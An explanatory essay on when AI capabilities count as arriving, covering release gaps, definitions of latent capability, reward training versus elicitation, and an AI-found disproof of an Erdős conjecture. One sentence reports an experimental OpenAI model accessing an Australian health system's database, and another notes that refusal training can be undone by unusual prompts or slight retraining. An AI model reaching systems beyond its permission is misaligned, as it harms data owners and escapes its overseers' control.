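Among capabilities demonstrated but not yet public, the longest wait is for the model that produced the 722 manuscripts. OpenAI had already used it for its September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* (Im, 2026) quotes OpenAI calling the model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". The proof took about 10,000 copies of the model working in parallel. The manuscripts took much less computing, an average of about three hours of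 ChatGPT Pro computing per result, so the amount of computing needed does not by itself explain why outsiders lack the model. OpenAI says it is working on a responsible release. On 29 November, twelve days after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Infobae still described the model as not public.

Carbon had the shortest gap between announcement and public access. On 28 October, Google announced its results and gave access only to selected security specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz told readers of his weekly AI newsletter, "No, you cannot use it." Thirteen days later, it was available to paying subscribers. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* gives the price as $100 a month.

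All these gaps are measured from an announcement, but staff must have had the capability before then. Companies rarely reveal the length of that earlier period. Google tested "swarm", a feature that turns one prompt into a team of cooperating agents, internally for five weeks before releasing a preview, according to International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet*. The cases are also a skewed sample, because a company that doesn't announce its internal results before launch appears to have no gap.

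### The date that matters to competitors

For competition between laboratories, the right date is when a capability first works inside the laboratory. A laboratory can use its best model on its own research as soon as the model works, and rivals who watch only its products will underestimate how far ahead it is.

Laboratories behave as if internal dates count. OpenAI and Anthropic both claimed the same mathematical result without waiting for a product launch. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain problems. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic then posted its own disproof, which Claude had found, and dated the finding to 16 October.

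An internal date is also the easiest to dispute. The day before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a result on a closely related problem. Buckmaster raised the concern that his unpublished work had influenced OpenAI's, which OpenAI denies. Nobody outside the company can reconstruct such a history from the date a model went on sale.

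The selected-partners stage matters to researchers outside the laboratories because it determines who can compete with the laboratories' own staff. Strominger got to use Super Chat because a former student of his worked at OpenAI. In *Getting Access*, a blog post from November 2026, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit relays reports that a small group of American physicists was arranging preferred access to models at three laboratories. Woit makes clear that this is partly hearsay, but such access would be an advantage that a public release date doesn't reflect.

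### The dates that matter for public risk

When a capability begins to pose a public risk depends on where the harm would come from. If a model can do damage on its own, the risk begins while only the developer has access to it. Rai reports that an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system's database, which did not require public access to the model. This is one reason some laboratories' safety rules apply before release.

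If the concern is misuse by strangers, the more relevant date is when paid or free access begins, and the safeguards in force also matter. Releasing the model to selected partners first can reduce the risk by giving defenders a head start. Google said that Carbon's first users quickly found previously unknown security flaws. Thirteen days may be enough to find such flaws, but every affected organisation still has to install the fixes.

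Releasing a model's weights changes the risk more than any other stage of release, because the company cannot recall downloaded copies and users can train the safeguards away. With a paid service, the company can still suspend accounts, tighten filters or withdraw the service.

In late 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it estimated that they trailed the best models of any kind by an average of about three months. By that estimate, the public could download and modify a model of a given overall ability about three months after the first one appeared.

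The average lag across many skills may not hold for the dangerous ones. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to attack computer systems is "by design, below what our pipeline can produce". Moonshot therefore chose part of the lag in that skill, and a less cautious company could shorten it. Kimi K3.1 Pro also lagged in overall ability, scoring 46 in November 2026 on an index that Hindustan Times cites, compared with 57 for GPT-6 Astra, which had come out about two months earlier. That gap is consistent with an average lag of three months, because only about two had passed.

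### The date that matters to ordinary users

If the test is ordinary usefulness, the date of free access can be much too early. Free ChatGPT users could try a reasoning model from January 2025, but they had to select it. Fast Company (2025) explains that reasoning models are slower and cost more to run, so companies tended to make quicker models the default and leave the reasoning models in a menu. OpenAI's confusing model names also made them harder to find.

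In August 2025, three days after GPT-5's automatic switch replaced that choice, Sam Altman said what share of users used reasoning models each day. Willison quoted his figures.

| ChatGPT users | Before GPT-5 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Less than 1% | 7% |
| Plus (paying) | 7% | 24% |

Before the switch, fewer than 1 in 100 free users used the capability on a given day, although OpenAI had been selling it for eleven months. Even among Plus subscribers, who paid for access, only 7 in 100 did. Willison remarked on how few people had used the old menu to move up from GPT-4o, the ordinary model.

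These figures come from OpenAI's chief executive and cover only the first days of a new product, and the switch was broken for part of launch day. They don't separate people whom ChatGPT moved to longer reasoning from people who chose it. They also count daily use, so more people probably used a reasoning model over a month. Many questions don't need one, and 100% was never the target. Still, the daily share of free users who used a reasoning model rose at least sevenfold within days, and most free users had gained no new permission.

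If a capability counts as useful only once most users have encountered it, long reasoning had still not arrived for free users in August 2025. Defaults can also change back. A year later, OpenAI was offering free users a quick model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with a "Think" button for harder questions, while Plus and Pro subscribers had a slider to set how much reasoning ChatGPT used for an answer. Free users could still get long reasoning, but they again had to know when to ask for it.

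## Can a model have a capability that nobody has drawn out?

Researchers call a capability latent if a model's existing weights support it but nobody has drawn it out. When outsiders first used GPT-3 in June 2020, nobody had yet asked it to write out the steps of a solution. A month later, the same weights produced worked solutions for game players. GPT-3 had no menu option for this, unlike ChatGPT in early 2025, where free users could select long reasoning, though very few did. Whether GPT-3 already had the capability in June 2020 depends on what "can" means.

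### What it takes for a model to "try"

Since the early twentieth century, many philosophers have held that a person's ability to do something means that they would succeed if they tried. In this sense a sleeping pianist can play the piano. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) adapts this idea to AI, proposing that a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds at the task whenever it "tries".

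They use quotation marks because they do not assume that a model has intentions. A model counts as trying to do a task when doing that task is the best explanation of its output. They suggest testing whether the output changes when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when only the wording changes. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", it should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and still answer 57 when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34". The answers need not be right. A model that answers 58 to both wordings, and 59 after the change to 24, is trying to add and failing.

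The test excludes accidental successes. If the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", the model gives the correct sum, but it would also say 57 if the first number were 24. Harding and Sharadin give the real example of BERT, an earlier Google language model. It scored well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shallow cues such as shared words, and did worse on examples in which those cues gave the wrong answer.

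They would test a model by asking it many questions under several sets of conditions, discarding the outputs that are not attempts, and counting successes among the rest. If the model succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. They set no general success rate because the right one depends on the capability. For something harmful, such as writing hate speech, even one success may be a concern. They warn that the result is less trustworthy when the model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

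Discarding non-attempts matters most when developers have trained a model to refuse certain requests. Harding and Sharadin think such training usually leaves the underlying skill intact but makes the model less likely to try. An unusual prompt or a little further training can often bring the behaviour back.

All this requires deciding what "the model" is. They identify it with its architecture and weights, which together turn a stretch of text into a score for every possible next word or part of a word. They treat the prompt, the method of choosing a word from those scores, and any filters on the output as background conditions. These are like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects vases for forgeries, since the expert keeps the skill even if the light fails.

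Their reason is that researchers already change prompts and sampling methods freely while claiming to test the same model. In general, a feature belongs to the model if every evaluation holds it fixed. They admit that the boundary is largely conventional. They would count a model as new if a harness chains many of its calls together in a complicated way, or if it receives any further training, however slight.

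### GPT-3 before anyone asked for steps

When users asked GPT-3 directly for the answer to a multi-step problem, it mostly failed. On Harding and Sharadin's account, that failure doesn't settle whether GPT-3 had the capability, because it occurred under only one set of conditions. Asking GPT-3 for the steps changed neither its weights nor the task. They hold that chain-of-thought prompts affect how likely a model is to succeed when it tries, not whether it tries. If a prompt existed that made GPT-3 reliable, it had the capability from the day OpenAI finished training it, and people discovered this in July 2020.

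The evidence is weakest on reliability. The players' hand-picked transcripts do not give a success rate, and the controlled experiments of 2022 used a further-trained version of GPT-3, which on this account is a different model. The GPT-3 of June 2020 could probably do short chains of arithmetic, but it is unclear whether it could do half of a school mathematics test. Zachary Robertson's running totals are even weaker evidence, because he did part of the work himself.

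An arrival date of this kind is hard to use at the time, since nobody in June 2020 could have given June 2020 as the date. A better prompt can move a capability's date back to an older model. A failed prompt cannot move the date forward, which happens only when someone shows that an apparent success was a coincidence.

### Three definitions from 2026

Researchers who train models have needed their own definitions, mainly to settle whether post-training gives a model new abilities or brings out old ones.

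Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a capability as present when a model's average performance over a range of questions and prompts is significantly above a baseline and remains so after small rewordings. They call a capability latent if prompting or steering can elicit it, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. Steering means changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes to produce its next word, while it runs.

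Their method, Unlock, first runs a model on the same questions with two prompts, one asking only for the answer and one asking for steps. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction. They translate that direction into the internal coordinates of a smaller or larger model of the same family, then add it at every layer while that model answers questions without being asked for steps. The weights don't change. The table gives the share of problems each model solved on GSM8K, the school mathematics test that Wei and colleagues used.

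| Model | Asked for the answer only | Asked for steps | Steered, not asked for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 9.2% | 64.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 16.0% | 77.3% | 74.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.8% | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.0% | 66.6% | 60.1% |

If the two right-hand columns are ignored, Gemma-2-9B looks like the worst of the four models. Its step-by-step ability was latent, while the 2-billion-weight version seems to have had little of that ability to bring out.

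Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, define capability separately for each problem, as the chance that one attempt succeeds. They treat a problem as beyond a model if the model fails all 128 attempts. By the statistical "rule of three", the true success rate after *n* failures and no successes is probably below 3/*n*, which here is about 2.3%. They treat a problem as feasible if the chance is at least 12.5%, an average of one success in eight attempts, and as in transition if the chance falls between the two limits. The definition doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from the model's capability, so a new prompt can change which problems the model counts as able to solve.

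Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base the distinction on a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. Mere possibility would be too weak a standard, because a language model gives almost every string of words some tiny probability. Post-training elicits a capability when it makes accessible behaviour more reliable, and creates one when it adds behaviour to the set.

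A formula shows how much elicitation alone can do. When a developer trains a model on rewards while keeping it close to its starting point, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where a large β keeps the model close to where it started. Suppose a model gives the right answer 1% of the time, and training pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β at 1, the right answer rises only to about 2.7%. With β at 0.2 it reaches 60%, and with β at 0.1 more than 99%. A user would see a sudden new ability, though training had only multiplied a probability that was already there. If the old probability is zero, or so small that no attempt ever succeeds, the formula has nothing to work on.

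Li and Liu think that getting past that point takes search, outside tools, feedback on intermediate steps or new information. Their position paper, *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, has no experiments and does not offer a single way to measure accessible support, so two people with different budgets could disagree about the same model without either being wrong.

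| Account | A capability is present when | GPT-3 and multi-step problems, June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Harding and Sharadin | the model reliably succeeds when it tries, under some conditions | Present, if prompts for steps worked reliably enough |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | performance beats a baseline across ordinary prompts and survives rewording | Latent |
| Wang and colleagues | each attempt has at least a 12.5% chance | Different verdicts for different problems and prompts |
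| Li and Liu | the model can produce the behaviour within a stated budget | Accessible, if the budget covers a search for prompts |

Balasubramanian and colleagues' definition comes closest to how people ordinarily talk, because it separates what a model does for most people from what somebody could get it to do. It also allows two dates, one for when the capability is latent and a later one for when it is ordinarily present. But they call their definitions "functionally incomplete", since their categories did not always match how well a capability could be moved between models.

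### How much help is too much?

If a capability counts as present whenever *some* prompt brings it out, a model that can copy text would have every capability whose answers someone can write down, because the prompt could include those answers.

Harding and Sharadin's test catches the crude version, in which the prompt dictates a single answer, but subtler versions are harder to catch. Suppose the prompt includes a table of all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers. The model's answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when the prompt is reworded, although the model is only looking things up. An evaluator could detect this by putting a false entry in the table, which would not mislead a model that could add. But the evaluator has to think of that change, and Harding and Sharadin recommend only changes that the model might meet in real use.

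A prompt that explains how to do long addition is an even harder case. A false step in the explanation would mislead a human pupil too, and we wouldn't conclude that a pupil who follows a correct explanation can't add. No sharp boundary separates teaching a method from handing over results, so anyone who wants to date the capability has to limit how much help a prompt can give.

| What to limit | A strict rule | A loose rule | With no limit |
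|---|---|---|---|
| Information | One prompt for all questions, written before the questions are chosen | Hints written for each question | Any model that can copy has every capability |
| Effort | Eight attempts | 1,024 attempts and a perfect checker | A program that types at random has every capability |
| Training | No change to the weights | A little further training | An untrained network has every capability that training could give it |

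Loosening any of these limits can only move the date earlier.

The limit on information matters most, because if a prompt supplies part of the answer, the person who wrote it has solved part of the problem. "Let's think step by step" easily meets the strict rule, since the same five words cannot contain the answers to hundreds of different problems. Eight worked examples also meet it if they come from outside the test. Robertson's help was partly tailored to the problem, so the strict rule would exclude some of it.

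Choosing among attempts also supplies information. Someone who knows the right answer and picks the best of 1,024 attempts can contribute up to 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each answer on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Lucky guesses are much less of a problem with free-form proofs or computer programs.

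Limits on effort depend on prices, as success thresholds do, so the date can differ between users and move as computing gets cheaper.

Training is the most disputed case. Harding and Sharadin hold that further training produces a new model, but that if the skill took very little computing to produce, that is indirect evidence the original model already had it. They suggest measuring how hard a capability is to draw out by the amount of computing needed. By that standard, the model that AI21 Labs taught to use a calculator with a little training was probably close to having the skill beforehand. WebGPT is a less clear case, because its training taught it a set of commands it had never seen.

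### Does reward training add anything to a base model?

How to date the capabilities of reasoning models such as o1 depends on the limit on training. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, here called reward training. The model writes many solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. If reward training only brings out what the base model could already do, the capability is as old as the base model.

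Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving base models and reward-trained models many attempts at each problem. For mathematics, they mainly compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and an 8-billion-weight Llama model, with versions given reward training on school and competition problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, on six sets of problems. They gave the base models no worked examples, although such models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical replies without them.

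The trained models solved more problems than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every question set somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. Two models that other teams had trained to do well on the AIME started nearly 30% ahead of their base models but also fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

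Training on correct answers can reduce the number of problems a model can solve. Wang and colleagues say the crossover occurs because training raises some success rates and lowers others. As an invented example, suppose the base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training it solves one 90% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. Its average on one attempt rises from 10% to about 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model scores about 56% on average.

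Lucky guesses could explain the base models' late success, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the problems that the models rarely got right. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved at all, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. For the trained model, the figure was 23 of 25. On the AIME, it was five of six for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. The AIME numbers are too small to show much more than that some of the base model's successes came from sound reasoning.

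Even so, a base model that needs 128 attempts and a checker with the right answers is of little use to someone who doesn't already know the answer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a method that needs no checker. It uses only the model's own probabilities, raising them to a power to shift probability from unlikely answers to likely ones.

The method raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, rather than the probability of each word. Suppose one complete answer has a probability of 40%, and three others, which all begin with the same word, have 20% each. A model that always takes the most likely next word will start with the shared word, because its total probability is 60%, and end up with one of the 20% answers. If we square the probabilities of the whole answers and rescale them, the most likely answer rises from 40% to 57%. With the fourth power it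 rises to 84%.

Calculating this for every possible text would take far too long, so Karan and Du have the model write a passage, then pick a random point in it and have the model rewrite everything after that point. They keep or reject the new version with a probability that depends largely on how likely the model finds each version, and they repeat this many times as the text grows. They tested two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights each and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model that had already had some post-training. Their sampler nearly matched reward training on competition mathematics, the subject of that training, and did better than it on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

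Under Li and Liu's distinction, that gain would count as elicitation without any training. Later work partly supports the finding. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler with the same aim that runs 7 to 40 times faster and matched or beat the original on 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports little benefit on harder problems. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0% both with ordinary sampling and with Karan and Du's method, and 11.1% when it always took the most likely next word. The method also raised the share of AIME responses that never reached a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Better sampling therefore seems to help most where the base model is already fairly good.

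Other experiments have found that training can add new capabilities. Wang and colleagues invented four small systems of symbols for models to calculate with. In one, each letter stands for a position from 0 to 25, and combining "A, C, Z" with "B, B, C" gives "B, D, B". They gave models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families reward training on 12,800 single-step problems, then tested them on 800 problems of two to five steps. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable afterwards, with an average success rate of about 60%.

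Their explanation is that the success rates of individual steps multiply, which is also the idea behind chain of thought. If each of five steps succeeds 30% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 0.24% of the time, and 128 attempts will probably all fail. If training raises each step to 70%, the chain succeeds about 17% of the time. Training has only made existing skills more reliable, but the model now solves problems it almost never solved before.

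Whether this counts as a new capability depends on the limit on effort. At 0.24% per attempt, a model given 1,024 attempts would succeed at least once about 92% of the time, so by the most generous count that Yue and colleagues used, it already had the ability. A harness could also have drawn it out. If a program checked each step and allowed four tries at it, the success rate would rise from 30% to 76% for each step, and from 0.24% to about 25% for the five-step chain. But the checker would supply information the model lacked. The systems were also new to the models, so the single-step practice may have taught them rules as well as made them more reliable.

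*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reward training on a trillion-weight model, far larger than the others here. The share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while the single-attempt score kept rising. *Ring-Zero* describes the early phase both as an expansion of what the model can do and as the unlocking of latent capabilities. These descriptions contradict each other if "latent" means that the base model already had the capabilities.

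Training on a stronger model's solutions more clearly adds capabilities. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains one model on the output of a better one, let the student solve a wider range of problems. That fits the limit on information, because the student receives solutions it would not have found alone. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate over reward training unresolved. It suggests that such training mostly sharpens a model's choices where the base model already succeeds, and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

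The evidence favours dating much of the reasoning ability to base models, at least for the small open models in most of these experiments. It is much weaker for o1, whose base model outsiders cannot test. It also doesn't show that base models of GPT-3's generation had the same abilities. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that some developers now add a stage of reasoning problems and question answering between the main training and post-training. They count that stage as part of the base model's training, so some of what a recent base model knows before post-training may come from it.

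### Why a failed search proves little

A failed test shows only that the model did not succeed with a particular prompt, sampling method and number of attempts. To prove that a capability is absent in Harding and Sharadin's sense, an evaluator would have to rule out every set of conditions, and there are too many possible prompts to try.

Even with one prompt, it takes about 3,000 failures in a row to make a success rate above 0.1% unlikely, by the rule of three. An evaluator who sees only failures also has to check that the model attempted the task. If it refused every time, the procedure discards every output and leaves no evidence about whether the model has the capability.

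A new method of elicitation can succeed after the usual ones have failed. Balasubramanian and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B-Base for step-by-step solutions to a set of examination problems, and it solved 61.1%. When they steered it with a direction obtained by comparing the base and post-trained versions of a smaller Qwen3 model, it solved 71.3%. Its own post-trained version solved only 67.8%, but beating that score is less impressive than it sounds because the smaller post-trained model solved 75.6%. The direction also carried some information from another model's post-training, so a definition that strictly limits outside help might exclude this method. Still, someone who had stopped at prompting would have underestimated the base model, and later methods have often raised older models' scores.

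How much a failed search should change our minds depends on how often such a search finds capabilities that are there. Suppose we think a model is as likely to have a capability as to lack it. If the search would find the capability 60% of the time when it is present, a failure still leaves a 29% chance that the model has it. If the search would find it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%. But nobody knows these detection rates for methods that people have not yet invented. For example, an evaluator who asked GPT-3 many arithmetic questions in the usual way in June 2020 might have thought the search thorough.

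Some capabilities are easier to rule out, such as web search in a model that nobody has connected to a search tool. The best evidence that a model lacks a skill such as reasoning is that several different methods fail on it but work on closely related models. Gemma-2-2B, for example, scored only 13.3% on GSM8K when asked to work in steps and only 9.5% when steered, while both methods took the 9-billion-weight version past 60%. Another method might still work on the smaller model, but these results are a specific reason to doubt it.

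## How much more do older models do with later methods?

GPT-3 began to solve arithmetic problems in July 2020 because its users had found a better way to prompt it. An evaluator can look for such gains deliberately by retesting an older model with a method that people found after its release. A retest is a valid measurement only if the weights, tasks and scoring stay the same. If the older model then passes the threshold that a newer model seemed to pass first, the capability's arrival date moves back to the older model's release.

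Suppose two models get these scores on the same test. The numbers are invented.

| | Methods of the older model's time | Later methods |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 60% |
| Newer model | 40% | 70% |

Developers usually run a new model with the newest methods and compare its score with the one published for the older model, so readers see a rise from 30% to 70%. The other two cells show that 30 of those 40 points came from the methods and 10 from the weights. With a threshold of 50%, the older model could do the task, but only with methods that nobody had when it came out.

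Real results rarely split so neatly, because a method such as chain of thought may help one model far more than another.

### Measuring a method in training compute

Ten points on an algebra test and ten points on a reading test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, the computing power that developers would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. They call this the compute-equivalent gain and find it in three steps:

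1. Take a model trained with an amount of computing *C* and measure its score with the method.
2. Estimate *C′*, the amount of computing it would take to train a model that reaches that score without the method.
3. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Google trained several sizes of PaLM on the same amount of text, so the training computation rose in proportion to the number of weights. On two sets of school mathematics problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-weight version more than increasing the size to 540 billion weights did without it. The gain from prompting was therefore equivalent to at least about 8.7 times as much training computation (540/62). Prompting this way also takes more computation to run, because the model writes up to ten times as much text for each answer.

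Davidson and colleagues estimated gains for many other methods from published results. Only some of these methods leave the model's weights unchanged, as a strict retest requires.

| Method | Are the weights unchanged? | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Yes | More than 26 on one set of language tasks, about 2 on others |
| Chain of thought | Yes | About 9 on school mathematics, more than 67 on a letter puzzle |
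| LATS, a harness that searches among possible actions | Yes | More than 10 on HumanEval, a programming test |
| Toolformer | No | More than 20 on mathematics and factual questions, none on translation |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | No | More than 26 on school mathematics |
| InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions | No | More than 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests |

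Most of the methods had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Where a method required further training, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The figure for InstructGPT is so large partly because extra computing is an ineffective way to teach a base model to follow instructions. A huge gain can reflect a very good method or a very bad alternative. A method's gain on one task is also a poor guide to its gain on others, as Toolformer's results on translation show.

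A compute-equivalent gain can be turned into a rough length of time. If developers multiply the computing they use for training by *g* each year, a gain of *G* is worth

log G / log g

years of growth. With fourfold growth a year, which is an assumption for the sake of the example, a gain of 5 is worth about 1.2 years and a gain of 9 about 1.6. On school mathematics, then, a forecaster who had tested the 62-billion-weight PaLM only by asking for answers would have dated its performance more than a year and a half too late.

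Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. Many of their figures are lower bounds, since the enhanced model often beat the largest model available for comparison. They found smaller gains from chain of thought in more recent models, as we might expect once developers had started building it into their models. The measure also fails for harnesses that let a model do something the bare model can't do at all, such as play Minecraft, because no amount of extra training on text would let a model play without a connection to the game. A retest could move an arrival date furthest in these cases.

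### Which tasks have the most room for improvement?

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of openly available models from 2022 to 2026 to study how well people can get a base model to perform after post-training, given the computing that went into it. Averages would mix good post-training with bad, so they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models at each level of computing exceed. They then checked whether the estimate from one period still held for models released in the next.

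The table gives their estimates for base models trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about three times the number Davidson and colleagues give for GPT-3.

| Test | Attainable score | Did later models exceed the estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 82.8% | Somewhat |
| BBH (a mixture of difficult tasks) | 70.0% | No |
| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge) | 56.3% | No |
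| MATH, hardest level | 53.9% | Yes |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% | No |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | No |

Four of the six estimates of the share of models that the boundary covered were accurate to within two percentage points. In mathematics, people kept getting better results from the same amount of training.

The base models already scored close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, but far below them on mathematics and instruction-following. One reason may be that a prompt or a little further training can get a model to work through a problem it would otherwise answer too quickly, but can't easily supply thousands of facts the model never learned. Later methods should therefore change the arrival dates of reasoning skills much more than those of knowledge.

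This is weaker evidence than a strict retest, because newer entries often have newer base models, which may have learned from better text. For models with 13 billion weights, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score on the mathematics test rose from 3% to 94% over the whole period. Most of that rise can't be confidently credited to post-training methods, because two models of the same size may have had very different amounts of training. When the researchers plotted scores against computing instead of size, the recent gains were mostly at the high end.

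### An eighty-year-old conjecture in May 2026

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*.

A finer grid does better. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives the example of a grid with a spacing of one-fifth. Each point away from the edges then has 12 others exactly one unit away, because going five steps along the grid covers the same distance as going three steps one way and four steps the other. By choosing the spacing carefully, Erdős got the number of pairs to grow like

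n^(1 + C / log log n)

where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, and most mathematicians agreed.

OpenAI's model found arrangements that do. Will Sawin of Princeton later showed that the fixed amount can be 0.014. The points of Erdős's grid can be treated as numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from richer systems, which form grids in a space of many dimensions, and projected those grids onto the plane. The new step was to use a sequence of ever larger number systems instead of a single one. Number theorists already knew how to build suitable sequences but had not connected them with this problem.

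OpenAI said the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, targeted at this problem or given a harness for searching through proof strategies. The company had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the argument. Their paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, reports that the model generated the mathematics in one shot. People then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

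OpenAI later measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computing. Understanding AI reports that the internal model succeeded only half the time even with the largest amount. That is a high rate for a problem that had been open for eighty years, and it makes it unlikely that the model solved it by luck in one of thousands of attempts. But the problem was one of a collection, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many of the others the model failed to solve.

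### A public model finds the same disproof

Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got a public model to disprove the conjecture too. Understanding AI reports that the model was GPT-5.5 and that it needed "a small hint". Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, says it was GPT-5.5 Pro in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*. The weights are the same either way, since Pro is the same underlying model with a setting that does more computing in parallel for each answer, according to OpenAI's (2026) safety report on GPT-5.5.

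Hoel used Ma's result to criticise how people had read the announcement. He argued that to prove a new model is a step up, OpenAI would have to show that earlier models could not do the same thing. Otherwise, the success might come from a long search through open problems, from this problem being unusually easy, or from better elicitation. Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier.

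Hoel read Ma's exchange with the model and describes the hints Ma gave it. Ma said that a disproof was already known, asked for a few profound ideas, and then asked the model to expand on one of them. Hoel concedes that not everything about the result is known.

GPT-5.5's original training cannot have included the published proof, because OpenAI updated the model's safety report on 24 April to cover its sale to programmers, almost four weeks before announcing the disproof. The model could still have found the proof through a web search during the conversation, if ChatGPT had search available. Information from the proof could also have reached the model through Ma, who knew the conjecture was false and, if he had read the argument, which idea would work.

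### How much did the hints give away?

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, listed four conditions a mathematician would have had to meet to find the disproof. They would have had to spend a lot of time on the conjecture, try seriously to disprove it even though Erdős believed it, think it worthwhile to extend his construction to other number systems, and know enough advanced number theory to see that existing results could complete the disproof. Few people met all four conditions. According to Understanding AI, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto briefly considered a similar approach but gave it up because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail.

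Ma's prompts met the first two conditions. His choice of an idea to expand may have met the third, if he chose the number systems from a list that also contained ideas that would not have worked. The model still had to know the number theory and construct the argument.

Timothy Gowers, another of the mathematicians who commented on the proof, suggests measuring a problem's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct the solution. The hint "look for a counterexample" chooses between only two options, but Gowers thinks it was worth more than one bit here because hardly anyone expected a counterexample. In information theory, learning that something you gave a probability *p* is true is worth −log₂ p bits. Someone who thought the conjecture had a 5% chance of being false would gain about 4.3 bits from learning that it was false.

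A computer can make up for this hint with little extra computation. Gowers notes that an expert can always do without a hint of *k* bits by trying all 2ᵏ possible hints. A user can tell a language model in one run that the conjecture has been proved and in another that it has been disproved, which only doubles the computation. If the model then offers four ideas and somebody has to pick the right one, the choice provides two more bits, and pursuing every idea in both directions takes eight runs. Hoel similarly says the prompts could easily be automated.

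According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, two amateurs, Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto and his friend Liam Price, noticed in late 2025 that GPT-5.2 made little headway when told that a problem was unsolved. They learned to present problems as easier than they were. By 4 January 2026, they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a problem with no known earlier solution. Price also had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each attempt, and repeated this until he had a solution that seemed to work.

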